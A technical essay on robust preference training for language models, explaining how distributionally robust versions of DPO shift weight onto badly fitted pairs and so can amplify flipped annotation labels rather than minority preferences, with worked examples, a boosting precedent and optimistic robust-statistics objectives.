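# When robustness to preference shift amplifies annotation noise and outliers

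## Preference data, annotation noise and worst-case training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to match people's judgements about which of two responses is better. These judgements come from a limited group of annotators, whose preferences may differ from those of the larger and different group of people who later use the model. Distributionally robust training tries to protect those users by giving extra weight to the examples that the model fits worst, since these may express preferences that the data under-represent. But a badly fitted example may also be an annotation mistake, and giving it extra weight trains the model to reproduce the mistake.

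### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it: $y_w$, which an annotator chose, and $y_l$, which the annotator rejected. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how choices relate to the quality of the responses. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives every response a score, or reward, $r$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

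$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores make the choice a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points gives the better response an 88% chance. So even an attentive annotator sometimes picks the lower-scoring response, and the model treats this as normal.

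Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then tuned the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate model. Suppose a language model maximises a reward but pays a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually its own starting point. One can then read the reward off the optimal model's probabilities $\pi$: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains, for a model with parameters $\theta$, is the margin

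$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

and the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$.

The margin measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the margin is $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2, and 2.13 at −2. Below −2, the loss rises by almost 1 each time the margin falls by 1.

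When training starts from the reference model, every pair begins with a margin of 0 and the same loss. A pair ends up badly fitted mainly because training on other pairs moves the model toward the opposite ordering. Plain DPO already gives such pairs more weight because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, its gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it. The weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, which gives 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2. Robust objectives shift even more weight to badly fitted pairs.

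### Why a model may disagree with a label

The simplest reason for a negative margin is that the annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button, leaving a flipped label in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites earlier work in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that was presumably indecision rather than error. Language-model judges and reward models also make mistakes, which *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) counts among the sources of noise.

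The two responses may also be about equally good. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lists such near-ties among the reasons a recorded ranking is ambiguous. When two responses are exactly tied, either label is equally likely, so no model can get its expected loss below 0.69.

A label that contradicts most of the data can still be correct if it records a minority preference. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and annotators disagree about how much detail they want. An annotator who prefers the short answer has made no error, even if most people in the dataset prefer long ones.

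Finally, the pair may not belong in the data at all, because the response text is garbled, the prompt comes from an unrelated task, or the annotator chose answers strategically to maximise pay (a behaviour Xu and Jurgens also mention).

Annotation noise consists of recorded preferences that don't match the actual preferences of the annotator or the population the annotator represents. An outlier is a training example from outside the distribution one wants to learn, whether because it is mislabeled, corrupted or irrelevant. Whether an example is an outlier therefore depends on what one wants to learn, so a developer has to decide whom the model should serve before anyone can say that a minority preference is not an outlier.

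Minority preferences are hard to tell from annotation errors when a dataset holds only one vote per pair, which Kim and colleagues describe as common where human annotation is expensive. Suppose 95% of people prefer response A to response B, and annotators vote for the wrong response by mistake 5% of the time. People who prefer B then cast 4.75% of all votes for B (5% × 95%), and people who prefer A mistakenly cast another 4.75% for B (95% × 5%). Half of the votes for B are therefore errors, but the data doesn't show which ones. Collecting several votes per pair, or recording who cast them, can help. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation between annotators, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot.

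### Preference shift

Preference shift is a difference between the preferences recorded in the training data and those of the people the model later serves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One population of users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and another would like a secular one.

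Suppose every label accurately records the annotator's preference. Nine in ten annotators prefer the secular reply, and nine in ten later users prefer the spiritual one. The model that best fits the annotators has a margin of $\log 9$, about 2.2, in favour of the secular reply. Its average loss is 0.33 on the annotators' choices and 2.08 on the users'.

The two populations need not be separate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers a case where 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Training on the average produces direct answers, which suit the 40% badly from the start and would suit most users badly if the proportions later reversed.

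Such mismatches are likely. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) observe in *PLURAL* that developers have collected preference data disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. To widen the pool, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, but all of them spoke English, and over 40% came from the United States or Britain, by Agarwal and colleagues' count.

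Reweighting cannot account for some preference shifts because the data lack the relevant comparisons. For example, if no pair compares a spiritual reply with a secular one, there is no such pair to give more weight to. These gaps can arise because preference pairs usually contain responses sampled from language models, and the 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues examined gave similar responses. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included any that expressed traditional values.

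### Training for the worst case

Average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest mean loss over the $n$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Ordinary DPO is average-loss training with $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the mean over the data with the worst mean over a whole family of distributions:

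$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

Worst-case training is like a game in which the developer picks $\theta$ and an imagined adversary responds with the distribution $Q$ that maximizes the loss. The adversary chooses $Q$ from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which typically contains every distribution within a certain distance (the radius) of the training data. At radius zero, the adversary has no choice, and worst-case training reduces to average-loss training.

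If the set contains just the two populations from the bereavement example, worst-case training settles on a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69 for both. The users do much better than before and the annotators somewhat worse. But training has left the balance between the two replies where the reference model had it, so the model has not learned to give the spiritual reply.

Robust methods differ mainly in their choice of $\mathcal{U}$. For conditional value at risk (CVaR), the adversary may multiply the weight of any example by at most $1/\alpha$. It does the most harm by putting all the weight on the worst-fitted fraction $\alpha$ of the data, so CVaR is the average loss over that fraction. A chi-squared set limits the average squared change in the weights. Examples below a certain loss get zero weight, and above it the weight rises with the loss. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) set uses a logarithmic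 measure of the change, so every example keeps some weight, but the weight rises steeply with the loss.

Those three sets only reweight existing examples. A Wasserstein set also lets the adversary move examples to other prompts, responses or labels, with a penalty that grows with the distance. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, built versions of DPO on KL and Wasserstein sets to guard against preference shift. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, let the adversary change, within a limit, the probability that each label is flipped. Letting the adversary alter labels treats them as doubtful, whereas reweighting alone takes every label as true.

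Reweighting is appealing because it protects groups nobody has identified. A group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data cannot have a higher average loss than the worst-fitted fraction $\alpha$, so lowering CVaR lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every group that size. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) proved the corresponding result for chi-squared sets with radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, the radius is 81, which gives the adversary a lot of freedom to reweight examples. The bound also covers any other set of examples of the right size, including the set of all examples with flipped labels.

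Where developers do know the groups, they can restrict the adversary. In group DRO, the adversary can change only the weights of named groups, so the objective reduces to the average loss of the worst-off group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Across the training settings they reported, average-loss training reached at most 60.0% worst-group accuracy and group DRO reached 86.0%, though group DRO's average accuracy was about four points lower. They chose groups because a broad uncertainty set can make training prepare for implausible distributions. Kim and colleagues object to robust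 DPO for the same reason, since an adversary that can change the whole data distribution can put weight on prompts or responses that hardly ever occur.

### How the problem came to light

Two papers at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning showed the difficulty. In the earlier one, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, which had circulated since 2016, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) examined DRO with KL and similar sets. They proved that when the loss counts errors, the worst-case and ordinary criteria rank classifiers in the same order, as long as the adversary cannot drive the error to 100%. The most damaging thing the adversary can do is shift weight onto the misclassified examples, so the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest worst-case error. With the smooth losses used for training, DRO amounts to ordinary training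 with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

Hu and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to eight datasets. With a KL set, DRO had higher test error than average-loss training on all eight, from 15.4% against 15.3% on one to 30.8% against 25.2% on another. Some loss of accuracy on unshifted data is expected from robust training. More worryingly, DRO still did worse on five of the eight when they shifted the balance of classes in the test data adversarially. They suggested excessive sensitivity to outliers only as a possible cause.

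Hashimoto and colleagues wanted services such as speech recognisers to work for minority users without anyone having to record who those users are. They tested chi-squared DRO on text autocompletion, with crowd workers typing tweets in African-American English. It raised the workers' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. But Hashimoto and colleagues end the paper by warning that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) later took up that question in *DORO*, using an objective that first sets aside the highest-loss examples.

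Preference data make the question harder, because people can disagree about responses without anyone being wrong. Jian and Yang group noisy feedback and differing preferences together as "preference-level shift". This is mathematically reasonable, since both change the probability of a label given the pair, but developers need to treat them in opposite ways. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the worst-case distribution in robust DPO concentrates on high-loss pairs and that preference labels can be systematically wrong.

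Suppose a model fits eight of ten preference pairs with a margin of 2 and has a margin of −2 on the other two, one of which records a minority preference and the other a flipped label. Average-loss training gives each of those two a tenth of the weight, while CVaR over the worst fifth gives each of them half and ignores the remaining eight. The adversary sets weights from losses alone, so it can't distinguish the two pairs, whose losses are identical. When a robust objective raises the weight of a badly fitted pair, the extra weight may therefore serve an under-represented preference or teach the model a mistake.

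## Theory: how worst-case weights end up on wrong labels

The choice of uncertainty set determines how each example's weight depends on its loss, so a developer can calculate how much weight goes to minority preferences and how much to flipped labels.

### From losses to weights

For a fixed model, the $n$ training examples have losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. The adversary gives example $i$ a weight $w_i$, where 1 is its weight in average-loss training, and the weights must average 1. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) derives the adversary's best weights for a general family of uncertainty sets. The common cases can be derived in a few lines.

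CVaR gives the worst-fitted fraction $\alpha$ of examples the maximum weight, $w_i = 1/\alpha$, and gives the rest zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each example in the worst-fitted tenth has a weight of 10.

For the chi-squared set, it is easier to charge the adversary a price $\lambda$ for changing the weights than to impose a limit. The adversary then maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i - \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2.$$

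Setting the derivative to zero, and ruling out negative weights, gives

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\; \ell_i - \eta)}{\lambda},$$

where the threshold $\eta$ takes whatever value makes the weights average 1. Above the threshold, weight grows linearly with loss. If $\lambda$ is large enough that every example clears the threshold, the whole objective reduces to the mean loss plus the variance of the losses divided by $2\lambda$.

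For the KL set, the price is $\tau$ times the average of $w_i \log w_i$. The same calculation gives $\log w_i = \ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant, so

$$w_i = \frac{n\, e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The parameter $\tau$ works like a temperature. Each time the gap between two losses grows by $\tau$, the ratio of their weights is multiplied by $e$. A hard limit on the divergence gives the same formulas, but the radius then determines $\lambda$ or $\tau$, and a larger radius means a lower temperature.

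### What DPO's gradient adds

When the model takes a gradient step, the adversary's current weights act as constants, so each pair contributes its ordinary gradient times $w_i$. In DPO the ordinary gradient already contains the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, and the two multiply:

$$\nabla_\theta = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\, \sigma(-m_i)\, \nabla_\theta m_i.$$

The built-in factor is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as large at a margin of −2 as at a margin of +2. The losses at those margins differ by exactly 2, so a KL adversary at $\tau = 1$ multiplies this ratio by another $e^2$. The combined weight on the badly fitted pair, at −2, is then about 55 times that on the well-fitted pair, and at $\tau = 0.5$ it is about 400 times.

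The built-in factor is there for a reason. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it, the language model could degenerate.

### A dataset of 100 pairs

Suppose we give a partly trained model 100 preference pairs. Eighty record a majority preference, and the model fits them with a margin of +2 (loss 0.127). Ten record a minority preference that it has half learned, with a margin of −0.5 (loss 0.974). The last ten are majority pairs with flipped labels, so their margin is −2 (loss 2.127).

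The table gives each kind's share of the adversary's weight and its share of the pull on the model once DPO's own factor is included. The majority accounts for the rest. The pull columns assume that all pairs have margin gradients of the same size.

| Objective | Weight: minority | Weight: flipped | Pull: minority | Pull: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| Chi-squared, $\lambda = 1$ | 16% | 27% | 24% | 59% |
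| Chi-squared, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 21% | 44% | 23% | 69% |
| KL, $\tau = 1$ | 13% | 42% | 16% | 73% |
| KL, $\tau = 0.5$ | 8% | 80% | 6% | 92% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 50% | 50% | 41% | 59% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A mild KL adversary gives the minority more weight, but only up to a point. As the temperature falls, an example's share grows only while its loss exceeds the *weighted* average loss. The flipped pairs raise that average to 1.07 by $\tau = 1$, above the minority's loss of 0.974. Lowering the temperature further reduces the minority's weight, which is at most about 13% at any temperature in this dataset.

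The effect of a temperature depends on the spread of the losses. At $\tau = 0.1$, the highest value Xu and colleagues used in benchmark tests of their KL version of DPO, a loss gap of 0.2 has the same effect as a gap of 2 at $\tau = 1$.

Chi-squared weights are gentler because they grow only linearly with the loss. But a mild chi-squared adversary penalises the variance of the losses, and the flipped pairs account for three quarters of it. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ treats the minority best here, since the worst fifth happens to consist of exactly the minority and the flipped pairs. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the natural setting for protecting an unknown tenth of the data, the minority gets no weight.

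The other sets have the same problem at that setting. A KL set includes the distribution that puts all its weight on the minority tenth only if its radius is at least $\log 10$, about 2.3. At that radius the adversary can also put all its weight on the flipped tenth, and it does so because the losses there are higher. The worst-case loss still bounds the minority's loss, but training works to reduce the loss on the flipped tenth instead.

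The example partly assumes its conclusion by giving the flipped pairs the worse margin. If the two margins were swapped, the minority would take most of the weight. But there is a reason to expect the order in the example. A flipped label on an ordinary pair has a margin equal to minus the margin on the correct label, so it looks worse the better the model has learned the majority's preference. The model can learn a minority preference that shows up in recognisable contexts, such as prompts about religion, without changing what it has learned elsewhere. Flipped labels on near-ties add little loss and get little weight. A model that trains long enough to memorise the flipped labels will also stop assigning them high losses, but by then it has learned the mistakes.

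In practice, two things make the results less extreme than the table's figures. First, training usually works on small batches, and the adversary can only reweight pairs in the batch. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ and batches of ten, all the weight goes to the single worst pair in each batch. If a large dataset has the proportions above, that pair has a flipped label in 65% of batches, a minority preference in 24% and a correct majority label in 11%. Levy and colleagues prove that batching underestimates the worst-case loss, by an amount that shrinks as batches grow. Larger batches therefore bring the flipped share closer to 100%.

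The other is that the model responds to the weights. Take pairs of a single kind, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have flipped labels, and suppose the model can set their margin freely. Average-loss training settles where the pulls from the two sides balance, at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With the KL weights included, the balance point moves to

$$m = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

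In the example, 10 of the 90 majority-type pairs have flipped labels. Average-loss training would settle at a margin of 2.08, which gives the better response a probability of 89%. At $\tau = 1$ the margin halves and the probability drops to 74%, and at $\tau = 0.5$ it drops to 67%. The better response still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. Hu and colleagues proved the equivalent result for classification errors, that the worst-case criterion doesn't change the ranking of classifiers. Flipped labels can reverse an ordering only if the model can't set its margins independently, as in the worked example from the history of boosting below.

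### Groups with different amounts of noise

In group DRO, the adversary can reweight only whole groups, so it can't single out individual flipped labels. It can still put more weight on a group that has more of them.

Consider the best loss a model can reach on a group where everyone agrees but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random. The best margin is again $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, and the loss that remains is the irreducible loss,

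$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon).$$

This is 0.50 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) when 20% of labels are flipped and 0.20 when 5% are, and further training cannot close the 0.30 gap.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted group DRO to DPO. Their algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws a pair from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the pair's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The algorithm draws from small groups less often but corrects for this by scaling up their losses. On average, then, the logarithm of each group's weight grows in proportion to the group's mean loss, and after $T$ steps with step size $\eta_\alpha$ the ratio of two weights is about

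$$\exp\big(\eta_\alpha\, T\, (L_1 - L_2)\big),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the mean losses. Put in the irreducible losses, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps. The exponent is 3.0 and the ratio is about 20. Two groups that started with equal weights now have 95% and 5%, although the model already fits both as well as anything could. After another 1,000 steps the ratio is about 400.

How much harm this does depends on how much the groups compete for the model's capacity. Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to the prompt, so a large enough model can learn separate answers for each group. The lopsided weights then mostly slow down learning for the cleaner group. If the groups do compete, the cleaner group's loss can rise from 0.20 to 0.50 without making the objective worse, because the objective counts only the worst group's loss. That rise corresponds to a margin falling from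 2.9 to about 0.5, or the model's confidence in the response this group prefers falling from 95% to 62%.

The weights can also favor the wrong group. Suppose the model's loss is 0.40 on the cleaner group, where it could be 0.20, and 0.50 on the noisy group, where it can't go lower. The noisy group's weight keeps growing because its loss is higher, so the cleaner group, which would benefit from more training, gets less. Comparing the groups by regret, meaning loss minus irreducible loss, would correct this if we knew the noise levels.

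Real disagreement inside a group has the same effect as labeling errors. If one in five members prefers the other response and every label is correct, the irreducible loss is still 0.50.

### Two worlds with the same data

The example so far assumes we know which pairs are "minority" and which are "flipped". In general, no function of the losses, or even of the whole training run, can tell them apart. A small construction shows why.

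Take a set of similar prompts, each with a response A and a response B. One annotator votes on each pair, and 90% of the votes are for A. This split could have arisen in two ways.

- In the *error world* everyone prefers A, and annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time. The later users also all prefer A.
- In the *minority world* nobody makes mistakes, and one annotator in ten prefers B. Among the later users the split is half and half.

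In both worlds, each vote is an independent draw with a 10% chance of B, so any given dataset is equally likely in either. Losses, gradients, learning curves and anything else computed from the data therefore have the same distribution in both.

Now suppose the votes for B count $w$ times as much as the votes for A. A freely adjustable margin in favour of A then settles at $\log(9/w)$. The next table shows the regret on the later users, which is the model's loss on their preferences minus the lowest loss attainable on those preferences.

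| Weight on votes for B | Margin | Regret, error world | Regret, minority world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (drop them) | unbounded | 0 | unbounded |
| 1 (average loss) | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The right weight is 0 in the error world and 9 in the minority world. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ also ends up at a margin of 0, which is perfect for the minority world but no better than chance for users in the error world. As the margin grows, regret falls in the error world and rises in the minority world, and the two regrets meet at a value of 0.22. So no method that uses these data alone can guarantee a regret below 0.22 in both worlds. Choosing the margin at random doesn't help, because both regrets are convex in the margin, so using the average margin gives a regret no higher than the expected regret from randomizing.

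This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, because their method requires the user to supply the fraction of outliers. The correct fraction is 10% in the error world and zero in the minority world. The user can't tell from the data which world applies, so choosing the fraction requires other information.

### Information that breaks the tie

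Asking the same annotator about the same pair twice is the most direct test. In the error world, the two votes disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) if the slips are independent, whereas in the minority world they never disagree. Rechecking only the votes for B takes fewer repeat votes, because annotators in the error world will reverse nine in ten of them.

Asking *different* annotators about the same pair doesn't help tell the two worlds apart. Each additional vote goes to B with probability 10% in both, so a pair with nine votes for A and one for B looks the same either way. Extra votes do show how opinion splits on each pair, which is useful if some pairs are contested and others aren't. They also identify pairs where a single recorded vote went against a clear majority, but they don't settle whether the majority should overrule that vote.

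Knowing which annotator cast each vote helps separate errors from minority preferences, even when no question is repeated. Suppose each annotator votes on 20 of these similar pairs. If the votes for B are random errors, almost everyone votes for B at least once, and the average is two votes. If they reflect a minority preference, nine in ten annotators never vote for B and the tenth always does. This comparison can miss systematic errors, because an annotator who always picks the longer response to save time leaves the same record as one who prefers long responses.

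Group labels work in a similar way if the minority is concentrated in a known group, because the votes for B then come mainly from that group. But the ambiguity can reappear within a group, where 20% dissent may come from a smaller minority or from careless annotators.

A trusted sample is a set of carefully checked comparisons from people the model will serve. It can be small because, if 10% of people really prefer B, the chance that 50 trusted votes include none for B is about 0.5%. It is also the only item here that gives direct evidence of preference shift, since it can show that half of the users prefer B when only a tenth of the annotators did.

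The last possibility is structure in the inputs, which the two worlds above lacked because their prompts were interchangeable. If the dissenting votes cluster on recognisable prompts, a model can learn to predict them on held-out data, whereas it can't predict random slips. This evidence takes no extra effort to collect, but errors can have structure too. For example, annotators may consistently misjudge long proofs or code they don't have time to run.

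### The precedent of boosting

This problem had already appeared in machine learning in the 1990s, with boosting. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones. It trains them in sequence, and after each round it raises the weight of the examples that the latest one misclassified.

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost with two alternatives, including bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and doesn't reweight by error. Without added noise, AdaBoost was generally the best. Dietterich also tested nine of the datasets with corrupted labels. AdaBoost beat a single decision tree on six of them and tied on three before the labels were corrupted. With 20% of the labels wrong, it beat the single tree on three and lost on six.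 Against bagging, it had five wins and no losses without corruption, but no wins and six losses with 20% of the labels wrong.

Dietterich also found that mislabeled examples soon held half of the total weight in one dataset, where 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20%) had corrupted labels. Their share reached one half because AdaBoost adjusts the weights after each round so that the latest classifier has a weighted error of exactly 50%. A tree that had learned the true rule would be wrong only on the corrupted examples, so they would get half the weight. The next tree would then train on data where the true rule does no better than random guessing. Many of Dietterich's later trees did perform close to that level.

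The resemblance to robust preference training is more than an analogy. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that one can view AdaBoost as DRO with a KL set, and write the KL objective as

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big).$$

Put in DPO's loss, $\ell_i = \log(1 + e^{-m_i})$, and set $\tau = 1$. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving

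$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

Minimising this is the same as minimising the average of $e^{-m_i}$, which is AdaBoost's loss. Lower temperatures are steeper than AdaBoost.

LogitBoost, a later boosting method, replaces AdaBoost's exponential loss with a logistic loss of the kind DPO uses. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that on an example with a very negative margin $m$, AdaBoost's loss is $e^{-m}$ while LogitBoost's is only about $-m$, which makes LogitBoost much more robust to wrong labels. Adding a KL adversary to DPO at $\tau = 1$ brings back the exponential.

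Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that AdaBoost's trouble with noise does not come only from its exponential weights. Their theorem covers every convex, smooth, decreasing loss that tends to zero for large margins. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can fit perfectly without noise, but on which minimising the loss with noisy labels produces a classifier that gets half the examples wrong. Stopping early or limiting the size of the coefficients does not prevent this. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, list the logistic loss among those covered.

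Their construction needs only four examples, all with the label +1 and described by two features. One sits at $(1, 0)$, two at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ and one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$, for a small $\gamma$. The first feature alone is enough to classify all four correctly. But giving the three small examples a comfortable margin this way requires a large first coefficient, and a flipped copy of $(1, 0)$ then incurs a very large loss. The total loss is lower if the first coefficient stays modest and the second one grows, which raises the margin at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ a lot and lowers it at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ a little. With DPO's logistic loss, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 10% flips, the best coefficients are about 2.3 and 18.8. The margins are then 2.3 at $(1, 0)$, 0.96 at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ and −0.16 for the pair at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, so the classifier gets that pair wrong even though both examples are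 correctly labelled and the flips were spread evenly.

This also applies to average-loss DPO, at least for simple models. Ramesh and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes tune only a language model's last layer. If the reference model is also uniform, the DPO margin is a linear function of the difference between two feature vectors, as in the theorem. So a robust objective worsens a weakness that average-loss DPO already has.

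Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, dispute the usual reading of the result and blame the linear model. They show that a boosting algorithm of the same general design, with the same losses, learns the best possible predictor on Long and Servedio's data when it builds decision trees or other richer models. Long and Servedio had remarked that a model free to choose any function could keep the loss on every mistake equally low by being equally unsure everywhere. The formula for the KL margin above describes the same effect, in which confidence shrinks but the ordering stays the same. A large language model trained in full is presumably closer to the flexible case than to the linear one, but it still has to generalise from limited data, so pairs share parameters and a mistake on one can spread to others.

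The opposite extreme, weighting every example equally, can also fail. The "unhinged" loss, $1 - m$, does this however badly the model fits an example, and if the coefficients are bounded, random label flips don't change the classifier that minimises it. But in their 2021 paper, Long and Servedio construct clean, perfectly separable data with three distinct points on which that classifier gets half the examples wrong. Minimising the loss keeps increasing margins that are already large instead of correcting the misclassified points. They write that AdaBoost's extra weight on misclassified examples is key to its ability to boost, but add that the unhinged loss has done reasonably well on natural data.

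## Theory: objectives that guard against shift and outliers together

### The order of the moves

Annotation errors are already in the data when the developer trains the model, but users with other preferences arrive afterwards. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, attribute the difference between DRO and robust statistics to this timing. In DRO, the adversary acts after the developer, whereas in robust statistics, the older study of estimation from contaminated samples, the adversary corrupts the data before the statistician acts.

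Whoever moves second has the advantage. A developer who moves first must prepare for every distribution in the uncertainty set, which gives the min-max objective of DRO. A statistician who moves second can try to undo the damage, and Blanchet and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big],$$

where the set $\mathcal{R}$ contains distributions that the data might have had before the contamination. Only one word has changed, from "max" to "min", but it reverses the treatment of large losses. The adversary in DRO moves weight onto the badly fitted examples, and the optimistic statistician moves it away from them.

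Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, ask why DRO doesn't discount outliers even when its uncertainty set allows for contamination. Suppose the true distribution may differ from the data in a small fraction $\delta$ of the examples, which can be moved anywhere. The worst-case loss is then at least $(1-\delta)$ times the average loss plus $\delta$ times the largest possible loss. For an unbounded loss, such as DPO's, that is infinite for every $\delta$ above zero.

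Chan and colleagues attribute the emphasis on large losses to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. If the distribution could be anything, a strange example may be genuine. If it is known to be, say, a bell curve with an unknown centre, one can rule out distributions with a cluster of examples far from the rest, and they argue that the emphasis on large losses then disappears. Preference data offer no such family, because a population in which 10% of people dissent is as natural as one in which nobody does.

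### Optimistic objectives

Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning*, showed that several established methods for dealing with outliers can be written as optimistic problems. The simplest case is least trimmed squares, which fits a regression line while ignoring the $j$ largest errors. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) writes it as a joint minimisation over the line and the subset of $n-j$ points to keep. For any given line, the subset with the smallest total error leaves out the $j$ points with the largest errors, so minimising over subsets removes those points from the fit.

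Jiang and Xie (2021), in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, recover many more robust estimators this way. In an example that Blanchet and colleagues reproduce, the problem is to estimate the centre $\theta$ of some numbers $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \omega_i(\theta - \xi_i)^2$$

over both $\theta$ and positive weights with $\sum_i 1/\omega_i = n^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances $|\theta - \xi_i|$. Substituting them leaves the square of the average distance, which is smallest at the median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 and the median is 3. At the median, the number 4 has 97 times the weight of the number 100.

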